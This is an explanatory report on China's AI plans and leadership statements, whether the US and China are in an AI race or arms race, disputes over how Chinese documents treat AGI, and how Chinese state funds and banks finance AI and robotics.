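# China's AI ambitions and the debate over an AI arms race with the United States

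## What the race claim says and how it could be tested

China's government has pursued leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as national policy since 2017. The United States is still ahead, and many American officials describe the two countries as being in a race, or an arms race, that one of them will win. In a clip played on *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast episode from the Washington think tank Brookings, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said on the episode that "race" is the wrong word because it "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic." R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House cyber diplomat, mostly agreed. He thinks American politicians use the race largely to justify policies after the fact, but he also sees a real imperative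 to race in Chinese politics and economics.

At a Senate hearing in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Burgum warned that "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China." Baseload is electricity from power stations that run around the clock, so Burgum was not talking mainly about weapons. Chan later spoke of a US-China AI race after all, in a recorded explainer on the Chinese model Kimi K3, and called it "a contest between nations over global power and influence." The two statements can be reconciled because "AI race" covers several claims, and a person can reject one while holding another.

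Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost all of them. Neither has an agreed test. Edelman told Brookings that nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it exists already. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. US export controls restrict China's access to compute by banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or requiring licences for them.

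An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. With a closed model, the company keeps the parameters, sells access and can cut it off. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, as Chan wrote in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, as distinct from its invention. Edelman would bet on the United States for invention but thinks its diffusion may be slower.

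### Who makes AI policy in China

Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, describes China's bureaucracy for American diplomats in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* He writes that the Communist Party holds the real political power, partly through commissions that senior leaders chair and partly through Party committees inside state bodies. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans. Ministries and agencies below it write nearly all the regulations and do most of the detailed work.

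The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, leads AI Plus, the national initiative to use AI across industry, services and government. The Cyberspace Administration writes and enforces the binding rules on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 plan and now also serves as the office of a Party commission on science, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial applications. Sheehan says outsiders can only guess at much of the internal politics. For instance, after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, but it never announced this, and he does not know how well the arrangement works.

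China's military AI has its own institutions, so a document from a civilian ministry is poor evidence about what the army is buying. The Asia Society lists the main bodies behind military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. They include state-owned defence companies, as well as the Equipment Development Department and the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

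### How binding a plan is

A Chinese five-year plan is closer to a statement of priorities than to a set of orders. The current plan is available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. It labels each of its 20 headline indicators "binding" or "anticipatory". The eight binding ones concern schooling, the environment, energy and grain. The three on innovation (research spending, patents, and the digital industries' share of the economy) are all anticipatory.

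The label affects what officials have to do. The government divides binding targets into tasks and assigns responsibility for each. For industrial development, which includes most AI policy, it commits to creating a "favorable policy, institutional, and legal environment" and leaves the rest to others.

A new planning law tightened the system somewhat. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 12 March 2026, the same day it approved the Five-Year Plan. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) describes the sequence the law fixes: the Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the legislature reviews and approves it. Wei's comparison of the three drafts with the final text, in *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), shows that the centre's reach grew. The first draft covered guiding the conduct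 of businesses, and the final version extends this to "social actors" in general. Under the December draft, local governments only had to follow similar procedures for their own plans, but the law as passed requires provinces to submit their drafts to the national planners, who check them against the national plan. Central funds must go first to the plan's major tasks, and superiors take into account how a region or department carried out the plan when they evaluate it.

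According to the summary in UNEP's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Development Planning*, the statute applies only to the Five-Year Plan, so it does not directly govern the 2017 AI plan or AI Plus. *Two Sessions*, an analysis of the law by the research firm China Policy, found that the links between plans and budgets were underdeveloped and that the penalties for unauthorised changes were too vague to be effective.

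Even so, a non-binding target can influence many people. The same analysis describes the work of Zhou Li'an, a Peking University economist who studies Chinese officials as competitors in a "political tournament" for promotion. Officials who want to rise have reason to pursue whatever the central leadership has named as a priority. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the 2017 AI plan with this kind of effect, saying it mobilised ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies. An AI goal in a Chinese plan is therefore good evidence of where officials will look for credit and firms for support, but much weaker evidence that anyone has spent the money or reached the goal.

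### Dates

- **2017:** The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model. Senator Chuck Schumer tells the Senate that people are calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recount.
- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes an action plan titled "Winning the AI Race".
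- **August 2025:** The State Council launches AI Plus.
- **12 March 2026:** China's legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan and the planning law.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and the two governments announce a dialogue on AI.
- **September 2026:** Xi visits Washington for a summit with AI security on the agenda.
- **November 2026:** The Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen is the planned setting for a further Trump-Xi meeting, with AI again among the expected topics.

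### Four claims under one word

The American action plan compared AI to the space race and said "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." *The Myth of the AI Race*, an essay of January 2026, objected that Washington was treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor." An article in Lawfare argued that AI has no endpoint comparable to planting a flag on the Moon. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) said that victories in earlier races of this sort had not lasted long or meant much.

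This objection seriously weakens the claim of a race to AGI, but it has much less force against the claim of an arms race, because rivals can build up weapons for decades without any finish line. The two claims therefore need to be considered separately.

**A military arms race.** In the strict sense, an arms race is two rivals building up military strength, each in response to the other. Two armies that both buy AI because it helps with logistics are modernising, and each would do so even if the other did not exist. Evidence of an arms race must show that one side changed its purchases or doctrine because of what the other side did. Some military dangers from AI don't depend on an arms race. Edelman worries most about an accident, such as a downed plane, that turns into a shooting war because AI has shortened the time for decisions and for talking.

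One version of the claim is **a race between states to AGI**, in which both governments are trying to get there first because they believe the winner would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The writer Dan Wang, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts this. Chinese laboratories trail American ones, but not by years, and he expects them to follow closely if an American laboratory builds superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, the leader would lose its monopoly, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy piece, thinks the answer also depends on whether AI will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms, and whether the two countries are struggling for survival,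 as in the Second World War, or competing for advantage, as in the Cold War.

A state race to AGI also requires both governments to be pursuing it. Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously but mostly want to put it to work. He allows exceptions, including DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu, but the ambitions of two executives do not amount to a state programme. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. If that is right, the claim of a state race to AGI fails because China is not racing towards it, even if the United States is.

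The race can mean **a broad contest for technological and economic strength**. Chan affirmed this version in his explainer, and it is probably what most officials mean most of the time. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that Washington is right to think of the race in terms of military and economic advantage, because advanced AI will reshape everything from weapons to medicine. This kind of race doesn't need a finish line, and a country can lead in one field while trailing in another. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and other machines.

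This version of the claim is too easy to satisfy, because any two large economies compete. A more meaningful claim would be that the two governments measure themselves against each other and change policy as a result. Evidence of mutual dependence, such as American developers building on Chinese models or Chinese programmers using Anthropic's Claude, complicates that claim but doesn't refute it, since rivals often trade.

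Chan describes American laboratories racing one another to AGI, and that rivalry drives much of the spending on compute. He put the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. Companies can race whatever the relations between the two governments, but the resulting headlines look like evidence for a national race. Company and national races are harder to tell apart in China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* argues that firms there must align with state priorities to secure support. If so, a Chinese company's burst of investment could be a response to its competitors, the state's wishes or both, and one has to check whose moves the company is responding to.

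*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the subject differently, into five US-China races: to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy, to shape the global technology ecosystem, and a race to the bottom. The first four fit inside the claims above. The fifth, in which competitors drop their standards to keep up, is better treated as a possible effect of racing than as another kind of race.

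| Version of the claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military arms race | Both armed forces buy more AI, and each side's purchases or doctrine change after the other's moves | Purchases that follow each force's own needs and timetable, whatever the rival does |
| State race to AGI | Both governments make AGI or superintelligence a goal, concentrate compute on it and guard the results | A government that puts diffusion first and lets its laboratories give away their best models; followers that catch up within months at no lasting cost |
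| Broad contest for strength | Both governments measure themselves against each other and adjust industrial, chip and trade policy to match | Policies that would look the same if the rival did not exist |
| Race among companies | Firms set releases, prices and spending by what competitors do, including competitors at home | Firms that move mainly on state instructions, or that hold back while rivals advance |

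Every row shares a difficulty, because the evidence for a race may be a result of acting as if there were one. Liu and Widder, who compared official and public talk about DeepSeek in both countries, argue that claims about a race authorise spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof of the race. The clearest case is chips, where Chan thinks US export controls have slowed Chinese laboratories but also driven Beijing to attempt a complete semiconductor industry of its own. That effort may well be racing, but it cannot show that China was racing before the controls. Showing that would require evidence of what each side was doing before the other acted, and sometimes the available evidence will not be enough. Edelman told Brookings that Xi would have called for domestic chips anyway, but that "we may never know" whether he would have found support at home for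 so costly a programme without American pressure.

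## What Chinese plans and leaders say

China's government was describing AI as a field of international competition five years before the United States imposed its sweeping chip controls. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) opens by calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are using it to strengthen their economies and security. This opening does not name the United States, though few other countries fit the description. The plan aims to build a first-mover advantage for China. American controls therefore cannot have created China's ambition, although they may well have changed it.

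### The 2017 plan

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

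Most of the plan concerns civilian uses, such as driverless vehicles, crop monitoring, hospital diagnosis and elder care, and it leaves the choice of technical approach mainly to companies. The State Council also wanted AI for social control, including new tools for the police and systems to detect shifts in public mood early and help preserve social stability.

A separate section of the plan deals with defence. The State Council wanted universities, research institutes and companies to communicate regularly with the arms industry and to share standards and research platforms with it. AI was to support military command, war games and equipment, and civilian researchers were to join major defence projects. Technology from defence laboratories was also to move into civilian use. The plan was therefore not purely commercial, but this section gives no quantities or dates and does not refer to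 any other country's weapons. It shows that China wanted military AI, but an arms race in the strict sense requires more than that.

### Xi at the Politburo, and AI Plus

Xi Jinping rarely speaks about AI at length. He has done so at Politburo study sessions, where an outside expert lectures the Party's senior leaders and Xi then gives instructions. At the first session on AI, in October 2018, Xi called the technology a "key strategic lever" for seizing the initiative in global technological competition, as translated in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

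The second came on 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. The newsletter ChinaTalk called the published account one of "precious few utterances" on AI from Xi himself. Even that account is second-hand. As the editors of DigiChina's *Forum* on the session pointed out, the fullest public record is a report by the state news agency. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.)

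Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and to master high-end chips and basic software. He wanted Chinese AI to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". He also called the risks unprecedented and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

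Xi also spoke of what China needs in order to "win superiority in the field of AI", in the English version published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jamestown translates the same words, 赢得优势, as "win the advantage". Superiority suggests dominance over a rival, whereas an advantage could be a strong position in a market, and the Chinese phrase can mean either. The sentence is good evidence that Xi wants China to be ahead, but it doesn't show how far ahead or in what respects.

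Four months later, the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which gave detailed instructions for AI Plus, an initiative the government had announced in 2024. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council asks for AI in crop breeding, factory design, classrooms, companionship for the elderly and public security. It wants officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. To support this, it promises work on AI chips, very large computing clusters and data. It also promotes open-source software, including by encouraging universities to give course credit to students who contribute to it.

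The headline target is for use of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent is software that carries out tasks by itself, and widespread use of agents would be a large change. But the State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables among the devices, and it doesn't say what the 70% and 90% are percentages of. If the count is generous, China could get much of the way to 70% just by replacing existing phones with AI-equipped ones.

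| By | 2017 plan | AI Plus opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world; core industry above 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Devices and agents above 70%; AI integrated into six fields |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | Devices and agents above 90%; AI a major source of growth |
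| 2035 | | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

The 2017 goals compare China with other countries, while the 2025 goals measure how widely Chinese people and firms use AI. Officials still present this wider use as a way of competing, and one in which China starts with an advantage. According to an official textbook summarised in Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025), China is still weak in fundamental theory and core technologies, so it should use its factories and huge market to improve the technology through practice. The textbook adds that taking the lead in industrial uses is crucial because international competition is intensifying.

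### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The plan that the legislature approved in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Yet none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI. The closest is the digital industries' share of the economy, which the planners hope will rise from 10.5% to 12.5%.

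The language on chips is urgent. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will use "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and several other technologies. A box of projects lists improvements to advanced chipmaking, the equipment and materials it needs, high-performance processors and high-density memory. Another box, on frontier science, lists AI first, including AI chips and their software, new model designs, research on making models' decisions interpretable, and work on security.

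The passage on computing power is more restrained. The government will speed up regional computing hubs, but it commits only to feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters, which a crash programme to build AGI would presumably need. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the main concern is to get more out of existing hardware. Local governments had raced to build data centres with little regard for demand, and the new plan calls for "orderly" construction and a national system to direct work to underused machines. She attributes this focus to American export controls. If she is right, this is a clear case of China changing policy in response to an American move, as one would expect if the two countries were in a broad contest for strength.

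The planners devote a chapter to AI Plus, in which they aim to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". They encourage work on AI that handles several kinds of data, on agents, on robots and on swarms, then use part of a sentence to say that China should explore pathways towards general AI. They also list a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" last among projects in brain science, next to new treatments for brain disease.

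The military chapters are short and contain no figures for AI. The armed forces are to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities" and to adopt advanced civilian technology through better channels. Developing counter-capabilities implies that the planners expect an opponent to have intelligent weapons, and this is the closest either plan comes to describing an arms race. But the planners don't name the opponent or indicate that a particular foreign purchase prompted the decision.

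### Xi speaks to foreigners

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) has a very different tone. Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi told an international audience that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not any country's solo performance. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and promoted the new international AI organisation that China has founded in Shanghai.

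He also criticised the United States without naming it, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He went further on safety than a diplomatic speech required, asking how people should get along with "thinking machines" and calling for AI to remain a trusted tool always under human control. His question implies that he has at least considered very capable AI, but he did not announce any intention of building it first.

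The Shanghai speech is not necessarily more or less sincere than the Politburo instructions. Xi had reason to sound cooperative to foreign guests and demanding to the officials who carry out his orders. Both speeches call for open sharing, help for poorer countries and control of AI. They differ on winning, where the Politburo instructions are the better guide to what officials will try to do.

Xi also put the value of China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. In 2017, the State Council set the same figure as its 2030 target for the core AI industry. If the two categories match, China met the target four years early. But they may not match, and because the government chooses its own definitions, it could have met the target partly by widening them.

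### "General" or "general-purpose"

Much of the dispute about China's aims is over the meaning of one term, 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two, 通用, mean something like "in general use" or "for all purposes". The writer Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, therefore translates the term as "general-purpose AI". In her view, "general" describes what the tool can be used for, whereas American definitions of AGI usually refer to human-like intelligence.

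William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at CSET, think this is a distraction. Interviewed by Kuo in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, they say Pei Wang proposed the term 通用人工智能 for the same concept as "AGI". Wang was a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who is credited with popularising "AGI". Goertzel later admitted that he preferred the word order of Wang's version, "general artificial intelligence", but had worried that people would misread the initials GAI. Hannas and Chang's team has read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

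Hannas and Chang have the better evidence on the history of the term. But 通用 also has an everyday meaning in Chinese policy, as the opposite of "specialised". When the industry ministry discussed AI in June 2025, it used 通用 for general models such as chatbots and contrasted them with models for a single industry. The Five-Year Plan contains the same contrast in the sentence after the one on general AI. One official could easily read both sentences as describing versatile software, while another could read the first as describing machines that match human minds.

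Whether the 2017 plan appears to mention AGI depends on the translation. Its list of basic research includes the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. The DigiChina translators rendered 通用人工智能 as "common AI", which readers are unlikely to take for AGI. Jamestown translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and treats the phrase as the starting point of China's pursuit of AGI.

Small additions in English accounts also make the Five-Year Plan's commitment on general AI sound a little firmer or broader than it is. The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* prints the clause in Chinese: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general AI". EUCLERA describes China as "actively exploring" these paths, but the Chinese has no word for "actively". Staff of a US congressional commission, discussed below, write of "multiple pathways", but the clause has no word for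 "multiple", and Chinese nouns do not mark the plural.

### The case that Beijing seeks AGI

The Jamestown article makes the fullest argument from documents. It begins with the 2017 phrase and with the plan's call for AI with strong powers of generalisation. It then moves to local government, where the term appears openly:

- In 2020 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened with backing from the city and two national ministries. Its task was to build general agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans.
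- In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能, including the exploration of "new paths" to it through robots and brain-inspired systems.
- Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan for general AI, and Inner Mongolia held a competition that drew more than 120 companies.
- In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme on general AI covering robots, science, spatial reasoning, groups of machines and brain-inspired systems.

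These examples show that interest in AGI is not confined to the United States. The Beijing institute is the strongest example, because its stated task concerns human cognition and is hard to interpret as building "versatile software". The provincial examples are weaker. Inner Mongolia paired its competition with a centre for integrating general AI with industry, and Anhui's contest was about applications. Both seem to have used the term for large language models and what local firms could do with them.

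The argument is weakest at the national level. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and it reads his 2025 instructions as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. It also treats the AI Plus targets for agents as targets for "applied AGI", but an agent that books travel or checks invoices is useful well short of human-level intelligence. If every capable AI product counted as a step towards AGI, every country with an AI policy would be seeking it. The AI Plus passages on models call for efficient training and new methods, and they never mention general AI.

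*Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, takes a position in between. It notes that China has not officially made AGI a national goal, but reports that Politburo leaders explicitly discussed it in April 2023. That discussion is better evidence than any inference from AI Plus, because the national leadership used the term itself.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* relies less on official phrases than on Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most of the papers dealt with routine applications, but a significant number covered technologies that could lead to AGI, and the study concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. Many scientists can pursue AGI without their government making it a priority, but the study does show that such work existed well before the clause in the Five-Year Plan.

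CSET also argues that Americans look for the wrong signs. US companies pursue AGI through ever larger language models, so people assume that a country spending less on those models is less interested in pursuing AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines Chinese doubts about that route. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the leading state-funded institutes are trying alternatives in which AI learns through a body. A later CSET report finds that China supports such "embodied" AI both for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

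If that is right, the passages on robots and brain science in the Five-Year Plan matter more than the half-sentence on general AI. But robots are also an ordinary industrial priority for a country with an ageing workforce and the world's largest factories. Unless officials explain why they are funding a particular project, the plan would read much the same whether China was racing to AGI or trying to sell robots. The brain-inspired "general intelligence system" is harder to explain commercially, so it supports CSET's argument better than the long passages on humanoid robots do.

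Hannas and his colleagues at CSET agree with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and that the American focus on language models is too narrow. They object only to the inference that China has given up on AGI. Nothing in the published plans contradicts them on this point. But the state may still treat AGI as a minor goal, which would not amount to a state race to build it.

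### Growth, caution or rivalry

Costigan best explains how Beijing could acknowledge AGI without racing towards it. General AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks. She infers that officials regard it as a legitimate, longer-term research subject. Companies can talk about it, as DeepSeek's founder does, but they know from AI Plus where the state wants most of the effort to go.

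Kyle Chan's description of the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" fits this account, as does Matt Sheehan's description of a bureaucracy in which the state's economic planner leads AI Plus. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) goes further and calls the idea of a US-China race to AGI misleading, because China's strategy puts long-term development first. The economic reading explains more of the texts than any other, since they devote many pages to farms, factories and clinics. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, adds a domestic reason. Many Chinese discoveries come from state universities and institutes that are poor at turning them into products, and the planners want companies to take more of the lead.

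*Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the same plan surprisingly timid. Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 language models ranked highest in March 2026, yet the commentary described the central government's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". An AI-generated summary on Caixin's website says one reason is fear of unemployment, especially among the many science and engineering students whose first jobs AI could take over.

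The document can be called subdued even though it mentions AI 52 times, because most of those mentions concern uses and the planners sound worried about jobs. They admit to "considerable pressure" on employment, want AI to create work, and ask for government offices to adopt language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". This wording would fit a leadership that feared mass unemployment or one that simply preferred useful tools to speculative research, and we can't tell from the text alone which motive matters more.

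The reading that stresses rivalry comes from the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China. The Commission does not necessarily endorse the staff's views. Its *China Bulletin* (2026) compares the new plan with earlier ones. The new plan drops the 2021 plan's description of an era of "peace and development", and references to "reform and opening up" fall from seven to one. The planners promise to resist sanctions and describe great-power competition as more complex and intense.

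These changes are real, and the staff's method of comparing successive plans is good because it separates new concerns from stock phrases. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noticed a similar shift. He told DigiChina that the previous plan treated chips and AI as ordinary industrial upgrading, whereas the new one is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. The new plan's drafters had lived through the American controls of 2022 to 2025, which came after the previous plan was written.

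The comparison supports the view that this is a contest for technological strength in which China increasingly fears being cut off. The staff also write that Chinese leaders aim to use AI in ways that could erode American advantages. That plausibly describes the effects, but wanting to be safe from sanctions is different from wanting to overtake the country that imposes them. China's plans include both aims, and either could explain the passages on chips.

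Chorzempa compares China's plans with Washington's. The American action plan of 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese planners use military metaphors and want to win the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Both governments want to speed up AI development and its spread through the economy, and both favour open models. On this evidence, they describe the broad contest in similar terms. However, the Chinese texts contain no counterpart to the American laboratories' belief that the contest is above all about AGI.

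### How far to trust the documents

Chinese plans often follow events. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote of the first AI plan, in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets" and that the bureaucracy was only then starting to act. Plans can also miss what comes next. The 2021 Five-Year Plan, which predated ChatGPT, mentioned AI six times, and DeepSeek released R1 before the plan's term ended. The 2026 plan's faint interest in AGI is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories or the state will be doing in 2030.

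Officials read the plans to see what will earn them credit, so repeated instructions, such as those on chips and self-reliance, deserve more weight than a phrase that appears once. Instructions repeated across the 2017 plan, the Politburo session, AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan are unlikely to be just a drafter's whim.

What Chinese documents leave out is much harder to interpret, because governments do not publish their most sensitive military plans. A secret programme to build AGI would leave the public documents looking much as they do now. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* says that people fill such gaps with their own assumptions and even wonder whether China is hiding its own Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. It adds that Chinese academics and companies don't share a single definition of AGI, so even their public statements are hard to compare. However,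 an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity and money, which are harder to hide than plans.

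## How the state funds and steers AI

In November 2023, China's industry ministry published guidelines that called humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon issued their own robot plans and set up funds to pay for them. Within two years of the guidelines, more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese startups working on robots and other embodied AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 funding rounds. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* bases this account partly on interviews with investors and startup employees in China.

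One of the winners was Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker that had been fairly obscure since its founding in 2016. After the guidelines, it quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from private investors, a state-backed internet fund and Shenzhen Capital Group. Public funds from Beijing and Shanghai later invested too, and Unitree has applied to list its shares at a valuation of 42 billion yuan. The guidelines can't explain all of this, since robots were also attracting investors in other countries, but they help explain why public funds from several cities invested in the same company.

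### Announced, committed and spent

Much of the public money goes through government guidance funds. A government puts in the first capital and sets the priorities, while professional managers choose the investments, often alongside private investors. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, counts fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. They matter more now that foreign and private investors have pulled back. According to Wang, state-owned capital made up 82% of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024.

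Headline figures often include money that nobody has yet provided. The best-known example is the "1 trillion yuan" state venture fund, which the government announced in March 2025. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) uses that label in its summary, but later explains that the fund aims to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. The fund itself is a tenth of that size, and it also covers quantum technology and medicines.

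In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the NDRC, the state's economic planner, was drafting a five-year, 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as a projection of total investment. The two plans may not be identical, but the matching figures are a good reason not to add them together.

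| Programme | Announced or projected | Committed | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund (the "Big Fund") | | 139 billion yuan (2014), about 200 billion (2019), 344 billion (2024) | First phase reported a 125% return for 2014–2019 |
| National AI fund | | 60 billion yuan (January 2025), partly out of the chip fund's third phase | |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, mostly from others | 100 billion yuan (2025) | More than 25 deals, including some outside AI |
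| National data-centre network | 2 trillion yuan over five years, from all investors | Plan still in draft in June 2026 | |
| All guidance funds, all industries | | More than 13 trillion yuan by 2025 | About half |

The last row is the least certain. Wang gives a total of 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, based on each fund's registered capital, which is not the same as money paid in. Excluding infrastructure partnerships, she counts 6.4 trillion yuan against a target of 10.4 trillion. The 13 trillion in DiPippo and colleagues' study is therefore probably closer to what governments hoped to raise than to what they had. Wang also writes that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms, a category that can be very broad.

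The national AI fund appeared days after Washington tightened its chip controls in January 2025, and Wang takes this as a sign that American pressure sped up Chinese spending. It may have, but a fund of 60 billion yuan usually takes longer than a few days to arrange, so this one was probably planned before the tightening. The chip fund is clearer evidence that China was paying for self-reliance well before the controls, since it began in 2014.

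State banks lend on a larger scale. Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some big banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Cheap loans help a firm expand a factory or buy equipment, but DiPippo and colleagues think such loans are much less suited to long, uncertain research, because banks favour established borrowers.

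Direct subsidies have fallen since about 2022 as local budgets have tightened. The government increasingly steers the industry by telling others what to buy. In September 2025, the State Council introduced standards that give domestic goods a 20% price advantage in bids for government contracts. Charles Sun of Yale told DigiChina that some data centres using Chinese AI processors reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. DiPippo and colleagues argue that purchasing rules shift the cost of industrial policy from the state budget to buyers and make that cost very difficult to measure. A total for Chinese "AI spending" that covers only funds and subsidies therefore omits this cost, even if the headline sums it includes are too high.

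### Why the money goes astray

The national venture fund gives money to regional funds, which pass it on to smaller funds, most of them privately managed. Each layer adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. They often require a company to bring investment back to their area, even if the company could use the money better elsewhere. Wang found that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause forcing the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and those who can't pay may be put on a national debtor blacklist.

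National funds of this kind are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for returns, but by the time the money reaches a startup, the investor may want it back in three to five years. That makes it poorly suited to research that could fail.

Local funds also have to invest mainly in their own areas. Poorer provinces have few promising technology firms, so they back weak ones or copy what richer provinces are doing. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies rushed out similar language models, and by mid-2023 there were at least 130. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this a serious waste of computing power, though Baidu stood to benefit from having fewer competitors.

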